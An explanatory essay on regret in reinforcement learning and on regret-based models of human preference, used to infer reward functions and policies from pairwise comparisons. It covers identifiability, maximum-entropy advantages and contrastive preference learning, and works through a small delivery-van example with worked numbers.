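# Inferring actions from regret, and what regret-based models of preference assume about human competence

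## What regret measures, with a small example

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Regret is the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best behaviour available. Researchers have long used it to score learning programs, and more recently some have used it to describe people. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a robot at work and says which they prefer. Under the regret model of preference, they tend to favour the clip in which the robot's actions fall less far short of the best possible ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed this model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), to replace the usual assumption that people tend to favour the clip in which the robot collects more reward.

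Developers train AI systems on judgements of this sort. When software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can use the check as the reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that teaching, customer service and safety-critical decisions seldom allow a reliable check, so developers depend on human preferences. A preference is a choice between two things. To turn many such choices into a goal that a machine can pursue, developers need an account of what people were responding to when they chose, and if that account is wrong, the goal may be wrong too.

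### A van at a junction

A delivery van is at a junction, J, where it can choose "coin" or "road". "Coin" gives a reward of +2 and leads to D, where the only action gives +3 and ends the task. "Road" gives −1 and leads to R, where the van can "deliver" for +9 or "crash" for −11, and either action ends the task.

The van is the agent. J, D and R are states, the situations it can be in, and coin, road, deliver and crash are actions. Each action yields a reward, a number for how good or bad its immediate result is. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the end of the task. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the van is "take the road, then deliver", and another is "pick either turning with equal chance, and deliver on reaching R". Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the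 present state and the action.

Many tasks also discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which is worth 0.86 at the outset if γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. For the van, the road followed by a delivery is worth −1 + 9γ and the coin is worth 2 + 3γ, so the road is better only when γ is above 0.5. Knox and colleagues do not discount by default (γ = 1), which makes the road worth 8 and the coin 5.

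Computing regret requires two functions. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, regardless of what the policy would choose, and then follows the policy. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and its values are written V*(s) and Q*(s,a). They are easiest to compute backwards from the end of the task. At R the best action is to deliver, so V*(R) = 9. At D there is only one action, so V*(D) = 3. At the junction, Q*(J,road) = −1 + 9 = 8 and Q*(J,coin) = 2 + 3 = 5, so V*(J) is the larger value, 8.

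Action regret is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the expected return an agent loses by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Many papers reverse the sign and call the result the optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q*(s,a) | Action regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | road | −1 | R | 8 | 0 |
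| J | coin | +2 | D | 5 | 3 |
| D | (only action) | +3 | end | 3 | 0 |
| R | deliver | +9 | end | 9 | 0 |
| R | crash | −11 | end | −11 | 20 |

Taking the road has a regret of 0 even if the van later crashes, because regret is defined assuming the van acts optimally afterwards. The crash itself has the full regret of 20. Regret also compares an action only with the others available in the same state. D is a worse state than R, but the regret there is 0 because the van has no better action available.

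People who give feedback usually judge a segment, which is a short sequence of states and actions. Adding up the rewards over a segment gives its partial return, and adding up the regrets of its actions gives its segment regret. The two sums can rank segments in opposite orders. The one-step segment in which the van takes the coin has a partial return of 2 and a regret of 3, while the one in which it takes the road has a partial return of −1 and a regret of 0. The road is therefore worse on partial return but better on regret. Sometimes partial return cannot separate two segments at all. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a pair of two-step segments from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Both have a partial return of −2. One consists of optimal moves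 and has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4 because both of its moves go directly away from the goal, and each such move adds two steps, the move itself and another to undo it.

### Three uses of one word

In most reinforcement learning theory, regret is a property of a policy, or of an algorithm that is still looking for a good one. Murphy describes it as the difference between the expected reward of the agent's policy and that of a reference policy. If the reference is the optimal policy, which earns 8 per trip, a van that always takes the coin earns 5 and has a regret of 3 per trip. A van that takes the road and crashes earns −12 and has a regret of 20. For a learning algorithm, the standard definition, used in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025), is the optimal policy's value minus the value of the policy in use, summed over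 all episodes (repeated attempts at the task) so far. If the van takes the coin on its first ten trips, then discovers the delivery and makes it on every later trip, its total regret stays at 30.

This total is closely related to action regret. The loss of a whole policy equals the expected sum of the action regrets it incurs, which is why road-then-crash loses 0 + 20. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) even defines a learner's regret as a sum of gaps, one for each step, in a setting where the agent never stops and wants a high average reward. But a learner's total measures its performance over a history of learning, while action regret is a property of one choice in one state, regardless of who makes it or how they came to make it. Kim and colleagues, who sum regret over the steps of a single trajectory, add a footnote to distinguish their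 usage from the running total over episodes.

Economists who write about regret usually mean a feeling. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, began from evidence that people who choose between uncertain sums of money do not always maximise expected utility. He suggested that money alone may not fully describe what happens to them. A person who learns that another option would have turned out better can feel a sense of loss, and someone who expects this may give up some money to avoid it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year.

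*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a paper on how language models choose between gambles, includes a regret model of this kind. For each possible outcome, the model takes the difference δ between the payoffs of the two options and scores it as δ + κ·sgn(δ)·|δ|^α, where sgn(δ) is the sign of the difference and κ and α are parameters fitted to the choices. It then averages the scores, weighted by probability. Suppose the choice is between a ticket that pays 100 one time in ten and a certain 10, which have equal expected payoffs. With κ = 0.01 and α = 2, for example, the rare win scores 90 + 81 = 171 and the common loss scores −10 − 1 = −11, so the weighted average is 17.1 − 9.9 = 7.2 in favour of the ticket. The chooser therefore buys the ticket, because the regret of missing the big prize would be out of proportion to its size.

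Action regret has no such term. If money is the reward, both options in that comparison have an action regret of 0, because they pay the same on average. Action regret also doesn't depend on how things turn out. Suppose someone pays 1 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 when they could have kept the money. They lose 0.9 on average, so the regret of buying is 0.9 even if they win, though a winner presumably feels no regret. The main subject here is the regret of an action or a segment, rather than the feeling.

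### From choices back to goals

Predicting an agent's choices from the regret of each action also requires a rule for how the agent chooses. The usual rule is Boltzmann choice, in which the agent picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its score, and a higher β means fewer errors. Economists and psychologists know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. At J the Q* scores differ by 3, so a van that follows the rule takes the road with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 57% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 1. At R the difference is 20, and even at β = 0.1 the van delivers 88% of the time. The agent makes high-regret mistakes less often than low-regret ones, which is a good part of the rule's appeal as a description of people.

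Learning from pairwise preferences applies the rule in reverse, because the reward function is now the unknown. A labeller looks at many pairs of segments and says which segment in each pair is better. An algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes those answers most probable. Each answer adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability under the candidate reward function. An answer with a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3, so a candidate that makes many of the answers improbable is soon ruled out. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can then train a policy on the chosen reward function. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that short segments are easier to compare than long ones, and that many short comparisons yield more information than a few long ones with the same total length of footage.

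The search first requires an assumption about how the labeller scores a segment. The partial-return model uses the segment's partial return, and the regret model uses the negative of its regret.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no labeller, because it infers a reward function from the actions of a person or agent, called the demonstrator. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. If an observer sees a driver take the coin at J, the driver may value the coin at more than 5, which would make taking it the best choice. The rewards may instead match the table, and the driver may care little about anything beyond the next step. Or the driver may have made a mistake. An observer who assumes the driver is perfectly competent rules out a mistake before looking at any evidence.

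Both methods therefore need an assumption about how well people choose. The regret model's assumption is rather demanding, because regret depends on V* and Q*, which depend on the best course of action from each state onwards. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this will be less true where people have less expertise. Assmus and colleagues object more strongly that a labeller who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate regret. Simulations avoid this problem because a program with access to the true reward function can calculate regret, while a human labeller has to judge it by eye. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follows Knox and colleagues in holding that simulated preference labels should track regret under the true reward function.

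Two questions remain. The first is whether we can predict what the van will do if we know the regret of each action open to it, or how much regret it has accumulated so far. The second is how well a labeller must understand the van's task, and how far ahead they must look, before their preferences track regret at all.

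## How the regret model turns regret into preferences

Knox and colleagues predict which of two segments a labeller will prefer by giving each segment a score and converting the difference between the scores into a probability. The conversion is ordinary Boltzmann choice, so the score is the part that needs the most explanation. It is simplest in a deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

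### Scoring a segment

Suppose an agent in state s takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Beforehand it could have expected V*(s) by acting optimally. Now it has r and can expect a further V*(s′). The regret of the step is whatever it lost in between:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

For the coin at J this gives 8 − (2 + 3) = 3, the same as the action regret.

For a longer segment we add up the steps. When the van takes the road and then crashes, the sum is [8 − (−1 + 9)] + [9 − (−11 + 0)] = 20. The value of R, which is 9, appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The value of every intermediate state cancels in the same way however long the segment is, which leaves

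segment regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The partial-return model uses only the middle term. Knox and colleagues show what this leaves out with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the impact. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so it has the lower partial return, though most people would presumably prefer it. But its regret is lower, because the car's prospects improve greatly, while in the first clip they get much worse. The same problem arises in chess and other games that give no reward until the end, because almost any two mid-game segments have the same partial return, however well or badly the players moved.

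With minus the segment regret as the score, Boltzmann choice between two segments becomes

P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Knox and colleagues usually leave out β, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing it. The partial-return model has the same form:

P(first preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second)

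Suppose a labeller compares the two one-step clips of the van at J. Under the regret model, the labeller prefers the road with probability 0.953, because its regret is 3 lower than the coin's. The partial-return model gives the same probability to preferring the coin, because the coin's partial return is 3 higher.

The two models agree if the clips run to the end of the trip. The road followed by a delivery has a total reward of 8 and the coin route has 5, so both models give the road route a probability of 0.953. The clips start in the same state and nothing follows either of them, so the extra terms in the regret don't affect the comparison. This holds for any deterministic task in which both segments start in the same state and finish the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on this agreement. Its simulated labeller compares whole trajectories,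 so summed reward can stand in for regret. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to learn which steps made one better than the other.

The partial-return and regret models can predict different preferences between segments with different start states, even when both segments finish the task. Delivering at R earns 9 and the only action at D earns 3, so the partial-return model gives the delivery a 0.998 probability of being preferred. Both actions have a regret of 0, so a labeller who follows regret is indifferent between them.

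### Good decisions and good luck

The formula needs a correction when outcomes are random, because it can assign more regret to an optimal action than to a suboptimal one. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the optimal action and V*(start) = 0.5. If the agent gambles and loses, the formula gives a regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5. If it makes the suboptimal safe choice, the formula gives only 0.5.

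Knox and colleagues fix this by adding, for each step, the amount by which chance made things better or worse than expected:

[r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a)

For the losing gamble this is −10 − 0.5 = −10.5, which brings the regret down to 0. For the winning gamble the uncorrected regret is −10.5 and the correction is +10.5, so the corrected regret is also 0. In general the two r + V*(s′) terms cancel and leave V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the action regret.

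Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the uncorrected version as a model of its own. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They reverse the sign and call the score the change in expected return:

change in expected return = [partial return + V*(end)] − V*(start)

In a deterministic task this is exactly minus the segment regret, so the two models make identical predictions. In the gamble they come apart.

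| What the labeller sees | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, win | 11 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, lose | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Play safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A labeller who follows regret is indifferent between the win and the loss, and prefers even the losing gamble to the safe choice with probability 0.62. A labeller who follows either of the other two scores ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and playing safe becomes the right decision. The regret labeller then prefers the safe choice to the gamble, whether it wins or loses, while the rankings under the other two scores don't change.

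One of the grid tasks used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contains tunnels, and a vehicle that enters one comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is worth trying far from the goal but is a mistake close to it, since the vehicle may well come out farther away. If a vehicle near the goal enters a tunnel anyway and happens to emerge even nearer, its regret is positive because entering was a bad decision, even though its expected return has gone up.

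Their questions to labellers give a fair idea of what each model is about. For partial return, they ask which path has better immediate outcomes, and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" For the change in expected return, they ask, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They also point out that the answers can complement each other. A learner can infer from the partial return answers that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from the regret answers that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

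### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues define when a learner could work out how to behave from unlimited labels that follow one of these models. They take a task without its reward function and discount factor, and fix a segment length. The labeller judges every possible pair of segments of that length infinitely many times. The learner assumes the same preference model and picks a reward function and discount factor that make the labels most probable. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every such pick has the same set of optimal policies as the labeller's own reward function and discount factor.

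The regret model is provably identifiable. The proof assumes only that the labeller prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time, and is equally likely to prefer either segment when their regret is equal, so it covers more than Boltzmann choice.

The labeller's true reward function is among the candidates and predicts the labels perfectly, so any candidate that fits best must reproduce the labeller's probability for every pair of segments. Those probabilities rank all the segments by regret, because the segment in a pair that wins more than half the time has less regret. The best-fitting candidate therefore orders the segments the same way as the true reward function, including which ones come top.

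Regret is never below 0, and it equals 0 only when every action in a segment is optimal. The top-ranked segments are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Every optimal action begins at least one of these segments, and no other action appears in any of them, so the top group identifies the optimal actions in each state. A policy is optimal if it chooses only these actions. The candidate and the true reward function share the same optimal actions, so they also share the same optimal policies. With one-step segments of the van, for example, the road, the delivery and the only action at D tie for first, the coin comes next and the crash comes last. Under any reward function that reproduces this order, the optimal policy is for the van to take the road and make its delivery.

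The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will find the true rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected from a given kind of data. One such change, potential shaping, gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If we add 4 to the reward for taking the road and subtract 4 from both actions at R, every regret in the van's task stays the same, and so do the labels and the optimal policy. The shaped rewards therefore count as a success. But suppose roadworks later divert the road to D. Under the true rewards, the road is now worth −1 + 3 = 2, and the van should take the coin for 5. Under the shaped rewards, the road is worth 3 + 3 = 6, and the van would take the road. The guarantee covers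 the task that the labeller judged and may not carry over to a different one.

The regret model's inferences also depend on how the labels were produced. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with two states, good and bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving gives zero reward, but moving leads to the bad state, where either action gives a reward of −1. A labeller who compares single steps by partial return will tend to prefer moving to staying. A learner that assumes these labels reflect regret will conclude that moving is optimal and send its agent out of the good state.

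Collecting a preference for every pair of segments is also impractical, even in small tasks. Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments in a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid, and the people in their study judged 1,245 of them. In practice, a learner has to infer the remaining preferences by assuming that similar situations have similar rewards. It also needs a model of the task's transitions to compute the regrets that a candidate reward function implies.

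So the theorem is about how much information regret-based labels contain, which is much weaker than a guarantee that learning from people will work. It still counts in the model's favour, and researchers continue to cite it. For example, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits the regret model with better identifiability than partial return.

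### Where partial return falls short

Knox and colleagues found three situations in which even unlimited labels based on partial return can fail to reveal the optimal policies.

A labeller who never makes mistakes always prefers winning the gamble to the safe 0, and the safe 0 to losing. This is true whether the prize is 11, which makes gambling optimal, or 9, which makes it a mistake. The labels are the same in both cases, so no learning method can tell the cases apart.

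This problem can also arise without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step route at −4 per step. The route totals −8, so it is the better choice. If each step gave −6 instead, the route would total −12 and the agent should leave at once. A labeller who compares single steps by partial return will prefer a step of the route to the −10 exit in both cases, because the comparison leaves out the route's total. Longer segments would fix this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed segment length.

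A labeller who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. If the labels follow Boltzmann choice, the labeller will wrongly prefer the safe 0 to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. With enough data, a learner could estimate the prize from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, while Boltzmann noise also reveals their relative sizes. They warn that this depends heavily on the noise having precisely the assumed form, and Knox and colleagues call relying on it an undesirable crutch. The criticism seems fair, because a few misclicks would hide the difference between those two error rates. With regret labels, a learner doesn't need the errors, because changing the prize from 11 to 9 reverses the preference itself.

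Partial return also has a problem when a task can take a varying number of steps. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between the partial returns of two equally long segments, so the labels stay the same, noisy or not, but the optimal policy may change completely. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, it should get there as fast as possible. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, so it should avoid the goal for as long as it can. (This problem doesn't arise in the van example because every trip takes two steps.) The regret model can distinguish the two reward functions because a step towards the goal is optimal under one and a mistake under the other.

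Knox and colleagues report that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in grid tasks of this kind until they added a workaround. They suspect that this failure partly explains why researchers so often make all episodes the same length. Another remedy is to compare segments of unequal length, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected pairs in which one segment ended early.

The remaining failure occurs with one-step segments when the learner does not know the discount factor γ. Discounting leaves the first reward of a segment unchanged, so the partial return of a one-step segment is its reward, and labels based on partial return contain no information about γ. Which turning is better for the van depends on whether γ is above 0.5, but under partial return the labeller prefers the coin with probability 0.953 either way. The regrets of the two actions differ by 6γ − 3, so a regret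 labeller prefers the road with probability 0.92 at γ = 0.9 and the coin with probability 0.86 at γ = 0.2.

Developers of language models have mostly used one-step segments, treating a whole response as a single action. Knox and colleagues observe that developers then train the model as if γ were 0, even when the model will hold a conversation over several turns. The problem disappears if the learner knows the discount factor in advance, as Skalse and colleagues assume.

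Partial return works well when none of these conditions holds. If labels follow Boltzmann choice exactly, every episode has the same length and the learner knows γ, then every difference between rewards can be recovered from comparisons of single steps, and the optimal policies follow. The regret model's guarantee requires weaker assumptions about the task and the noise, but stronger ones about the labeller.

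### What the labeller has to be able to do

According to Knox and colleagues, the regret model assumes that people's errors follow Boltzmann choice, that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes.

Boltzmann choice allows for human error, but it is still quite demanding. The labeller errs 38% of the time when the regrets differ by 0.5, 27% when they differ by 1 and 5% when they differ by 3. To err at exactly these rates, the labeller has to register the exact size of each difference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly observes that an agent whose choice of actions is perfectly Boltzmann would have to estimate its action values perfectly. The identifiability theorem allows other patterns of error, as long as the labeller and the learner's model share them. For instance, Knox and colleagues describe a variant in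 which the labeller answers at random a fixed share of the time. If that share is one in ten, the probability of preferring the road falls from 0.953 to 0.91, so the road is still the more likely choice.

The preference for good decisions matters only in tasks that involve chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If people judge outcomes, the change in expected return is probably the better model. The original study found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, but it used a deterministic task, so it could not test whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

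Recognising optimal behaviour requires the most knowledge. If a labeller sees only the first step of each of the van's routes, they need to know two things to prefer the road. The first is the dynamics, meaning that the road leads to R and the coin to D. The second is the long-run consequences, which requires assuming that the van will deliver at R rather than crash.

If the clips start in different states, the labeller must know the best alternative in each. A clip of the van collecting 2 at J looks much like a clip of it collecting 3 at D, but only the first shows a mistake. In a complicated task, few labellers will know the best alternative in every state. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery task so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the optimal behaviour from most states.

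It would be enough for the labeller to rank regrets correctly, even if they got the amounts wrong. Suppose they think a delivery is worth 7 when it is worth 9. They will judge the regret of taking the coin to be 1 instead of 3, and will prefer the road with probability 0.73 instead of 0.953. They will still rank the van's five actions correctly. The ranking breaks down only when their estimate falls to 6, at which point the two routes look equally good. The theorem's proof derives the optimal policies from only the top of the ranking, so in principle the labeller would need to know only which segments are free of mistakes. That is still demanding, because they must never take a small mistake for an optimal move.

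The choice of clips can also make labelling easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if two clips start in the same state, the start value cancels from the comparison. In a deterministic task, the labeller can then ignore the best alternative and compare the clips by the reward the agent has collected plus the reward it can still get. If the clips also end in the same state, the end values cancel too, and the labeller only has to compare the rewards shown in the clips.

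A more radical option is to drop the optimal policy from the model. Assmus and colleagues assume only that the labeller can estimate, with limited error, how well the policy shown in the clips will do if it continues. A labeller can make this estimate partly from the clips, without working out what the best policy would have done.

Marklund and Van Roy relax the requirement further by allowing the labeller's beliefs about the future to be wrong. They imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid but mistakenly thinks that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right. This person may prefer segments in which the robot heads left. A learner that uses the regret model and treats the person's beliefs as correct will infer a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its partial return plus the labeller's estimate of what will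 follow, and fit that estimate separately from the rewards. The mistake then ends up in the estimate, so the learner can still recover what the person wanted.

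## What an agent's regret reveals about its actions

How much we can infer about the van's actions depends on which regret we know. If we know the regret of every action, we can identify the optimal ones. We can infer less from the regret of a segment, and less still from the average regret of a policy. To predict what the van will do, we must also assume something about how it chooses.

### What we can infer from each kind of regret

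If we know the regret of every action in every state, the optimal actions are the ones with a regret of 0. At J that is the road, and at R it is the delivery. We don't have to plan ahead, because each action's regret already accounts for the later consequences. When several actions in a state have a regret of 0, though, we can't tell which of them an optimal agent will take. If the coin gave +5 instead of +2, both routes would be worth 8 and both actions at J would have a regret of 0, so an optimal van could choose between them in any proportion.

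A segment regret of 0 is just as conclusive, since it means that every action in the segment was optimal. A positive sum means that at least one action was suboptimal, but it doesn't identify which. In the grid task, the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. A step directly away from the goal has a regret of 2, and a step into the outer wall, which leaves the agent in place, has a regret of 1. A three-step segment with a regret of 2 may therefore contain one step away from the goal, at any of three points, or two bumps into the wall. The van's task doesn't show this problem because the agent can make only one mistake per trip.

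This reasoning requires the version of regret that corrects for luck, since a lucky mistake can otherwise score better than an optimal action.

A policy's average regret leaves much more open. Let p be the probability that the van takes the coin at J, and q the probability that it crashes if it reaches R. The expected regret of a trip is

3p + 20q(1 − p)

where the factor 1 − p is there because the van reaches R only if it takes the road. This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The lemma expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of advantages over the states that one of them visits. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the version in which one policy is optimal, so that the gap becomes a sum of action regrets.

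A van that takes the coin on a fifth of its trips and never crashes has p = 0.2 and q = 0, which gives an expected regret of 0.6. A van that always takes the road but crashes 3% of the time has p = 0 and q = 0.03, which also gives 0.6. Both earn 7.4 per trip on average, so neither expected regret nor average earnings distinguishes them. If a van always takes the coin, its expected regret is 3 regardless of q, because it never reaches R. An expected regret of 0 does determine both p and q, since both must be 0.

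Regret accumulated over past trips has the same limitation, since a total of 60 could come from twenty coins or three crashes. The total also predicts the next trip poorly, because the van may have learned from its mistakes.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Every van with these rewards and options has regrets of 0 and 3 at J, but which option it takes there depends on how it chooses.

| How the van chooses | Takes the coin at J | Crashes on reaching R | Expected regret per trip |
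|---|---|---|---|
| Optimally | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 1 | 4.7% | almost never | 0.14 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 0.1 | 42.6% | 11.9% | 2.65 |
| By immediate reward only | 100% | never gets there | 3 |

The same pair of regrets therefore fits both a van that never takes the coin and one that always does. We need a rule that links regret to choice, and we can't derive that rule from the regrets.

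If we know the rule an agent follows, we can infer something about its actions even from its average regret. For example, if a van follows Boltzmann choice with an unknown β, an expected regret of 0.6 implies that β is about 0.46, so the van takes the coin on about 20% of its trips and crashes on about one visit to R in 10,000. This lets us rule out the van that crashes 3% of the time, but only because we assumed that agents seldom make very bad mistakes.

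### The maximum-entropy identity

In one branch of reinforcement learning, a version of Boltzmann choice follows from the agent's objective. A maximum-entropy agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy gives to action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, because −log π(a|s) is large when the agent does something it rarely does. The number α, known as the temperature, sets how much the bonus is worth compared with reward.

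To find the best policy in a single state, let Q(a) be the value of each action, including any bonuses the agent will collect later. The agent chooses its probabilities to maximise the sum over actions of

π(a) [Q(a) − α log π(a)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The derivative with respect to π(a), which is Q(a) − α log π(a) − α, must therefore be the same for every action, and so must Q(a) − α log π(a). The value of the state is the average of this last quantity over the agent's actions. Since the quantity is the same for all of them, it equals the value V. Rearranging gives

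A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a|s)

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) credit this identity to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. Because the probabilities add up to 1, V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/α), a smoothed version of taking the largest Q*. Researchers call these values and advantages "soft" to distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

For the van at α = 1, the soft value of R is almost exactly 9, because crashing is much worse than delivering. The soft value of D is 3. At J the road is worth 8 and the coin 5, so the soft value is log(e⁸ + e⁵), or about 8.049. The soft advantages are −0.049 for the road and −3.049 for the coin. Their exponentials, 0.953 and 0.047, are the probabilities of the two actions. Even the road has a small soft regret, because the optimal policy doesn't always take it.

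If we know α and the soft regret of an action, we can calculate how often the maximum-entropy policy takes that action, and we can also calculate the soft regret from α and that frequency. But different reward functions can produce the same policy. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju et al., 2025) proves that two reward functions have the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when potential shaping can turn one into the other, so the policy determines the reward function except for one free number per state.

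At higher temperatures, soft values noticeably change the predictions. At α = 10, a maximum-entropy van takes the coin 39.5% of the time, compared with 42.6% under ordinary Boltzmann choice with β = 0.1. The road is more attractive to the maximum-entropy van because it can earn an entropy bonus at R, where it has a choice of actions, but not at D, where it has only one.

Developers often replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as a language model before preference training. The identity then becomes A*(s,a) = α log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) takes as its starting point. Suppose the reference policy takes the coin nine times out of ten and always delivers at R. At α = 1, the new optimal policy takes the road only 69% of the time, although the advantages still differ by 3. We now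 also need to know the reference policy to infer actions from regret.

In every version, π* is the policy that is optimal for the labeller's reward function. It need not resemble the behaviour policy, which produced the segments. Suppose a driver who tosses a coin at J produced all the clips, so half of them show the van going for the +2. If the labels follow soft regret at α = 1, the policy we recover from them takes the road 95% of the time. To learn the driver's habits, we would have to ignore the labels and count how many clips show each choice.

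### Learning a policy without a reward function

Hejna and colleagues use the identity to learn a policy directly from preferences. Earlier algorithms based on the regret model learned a reward function and had to re-estimate the regrets whenever the candidate reward function changed. Researchers had tried these algorithms only in simple grid tasks.

It might seem easier to skip the rewards and fit an advantage function to the preferences. But an arbitrary set of numbers is not a valid soft advantage function, because exp(A/α) has to add up to 1 over the actions in each state. This is hard to enforce on a large neural network with continuous actions. A policy's probabilities add up to 1 anyway, so Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage in the regret model with α log π(a|s). The loss for a labelled pair is

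−log logistic( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π(a|s) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log π(a|s) )

where Σ₊ runs over the steps of the preferred segment, Σ₋ runs over those of the rejected one, and t is the step number. They call the method contrastive preference learning, or CPL. In effect, it assumes that the labeller tends to prefer the segment whose actions the optimal policy would be more likely to choose. Training raises the probability of the preferred actions relative to the rejected ones, much as one trains a classifier, and requires no reward function, value function or trial and error.

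Suppose a labeller compares the road with the coin many times and prefers the road in 95.3% of the comparisons. At α = 1, a policy that takes each turning half the time has an average loss of 0.69, and one that takes the road 99% of the time has a loss of 0.23. The loss is lowest, at 0.19, for a policy that takes the road 95.3% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. The reason is clearest when two segments differ only in their last action. The learned policy then matches the labeller's preference probability only if the ratio between its probabilities for the two actions is right. Once all the ratios in a state are right, the probabilities are too, because they add up to 1.

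The result is more precise than the identifiability theorem, which covers only the set of optimal policies, but it depends more on the form of the labeller's errors. If the labeller always prefers the road, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the coin approaches 0, and the advantage implied for the coin falls without limit. "Optimal" here means optimal with the entropy bonus included.

They also show that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, however little data there is. This offers limited reassurance, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for a reward function equal to α times the logarithm of its own probabilities.

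CPL's loss contains the discount factor γ, and the method assumes that the developer knows the value the labeller uses. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because labellers would find it hard to communicate their discounting, and they suggest that future methods could learn it. Knowing γ matters little for one-step segments, because the labels already reflect how much the labeller cares about later consequences. For longer segments, the developer needs γ to weight each later action.

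#### Too little data

With limited data, many policies can fit the preferences equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the labels compare only the first two actions and favour each equally often. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two fits the labels perfectly. A policy that takes each of them 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time fits just as well, even though nobody has judged the third action. This is normal in realistic tasks, which usually have far more combinations of state and action than comparisons.

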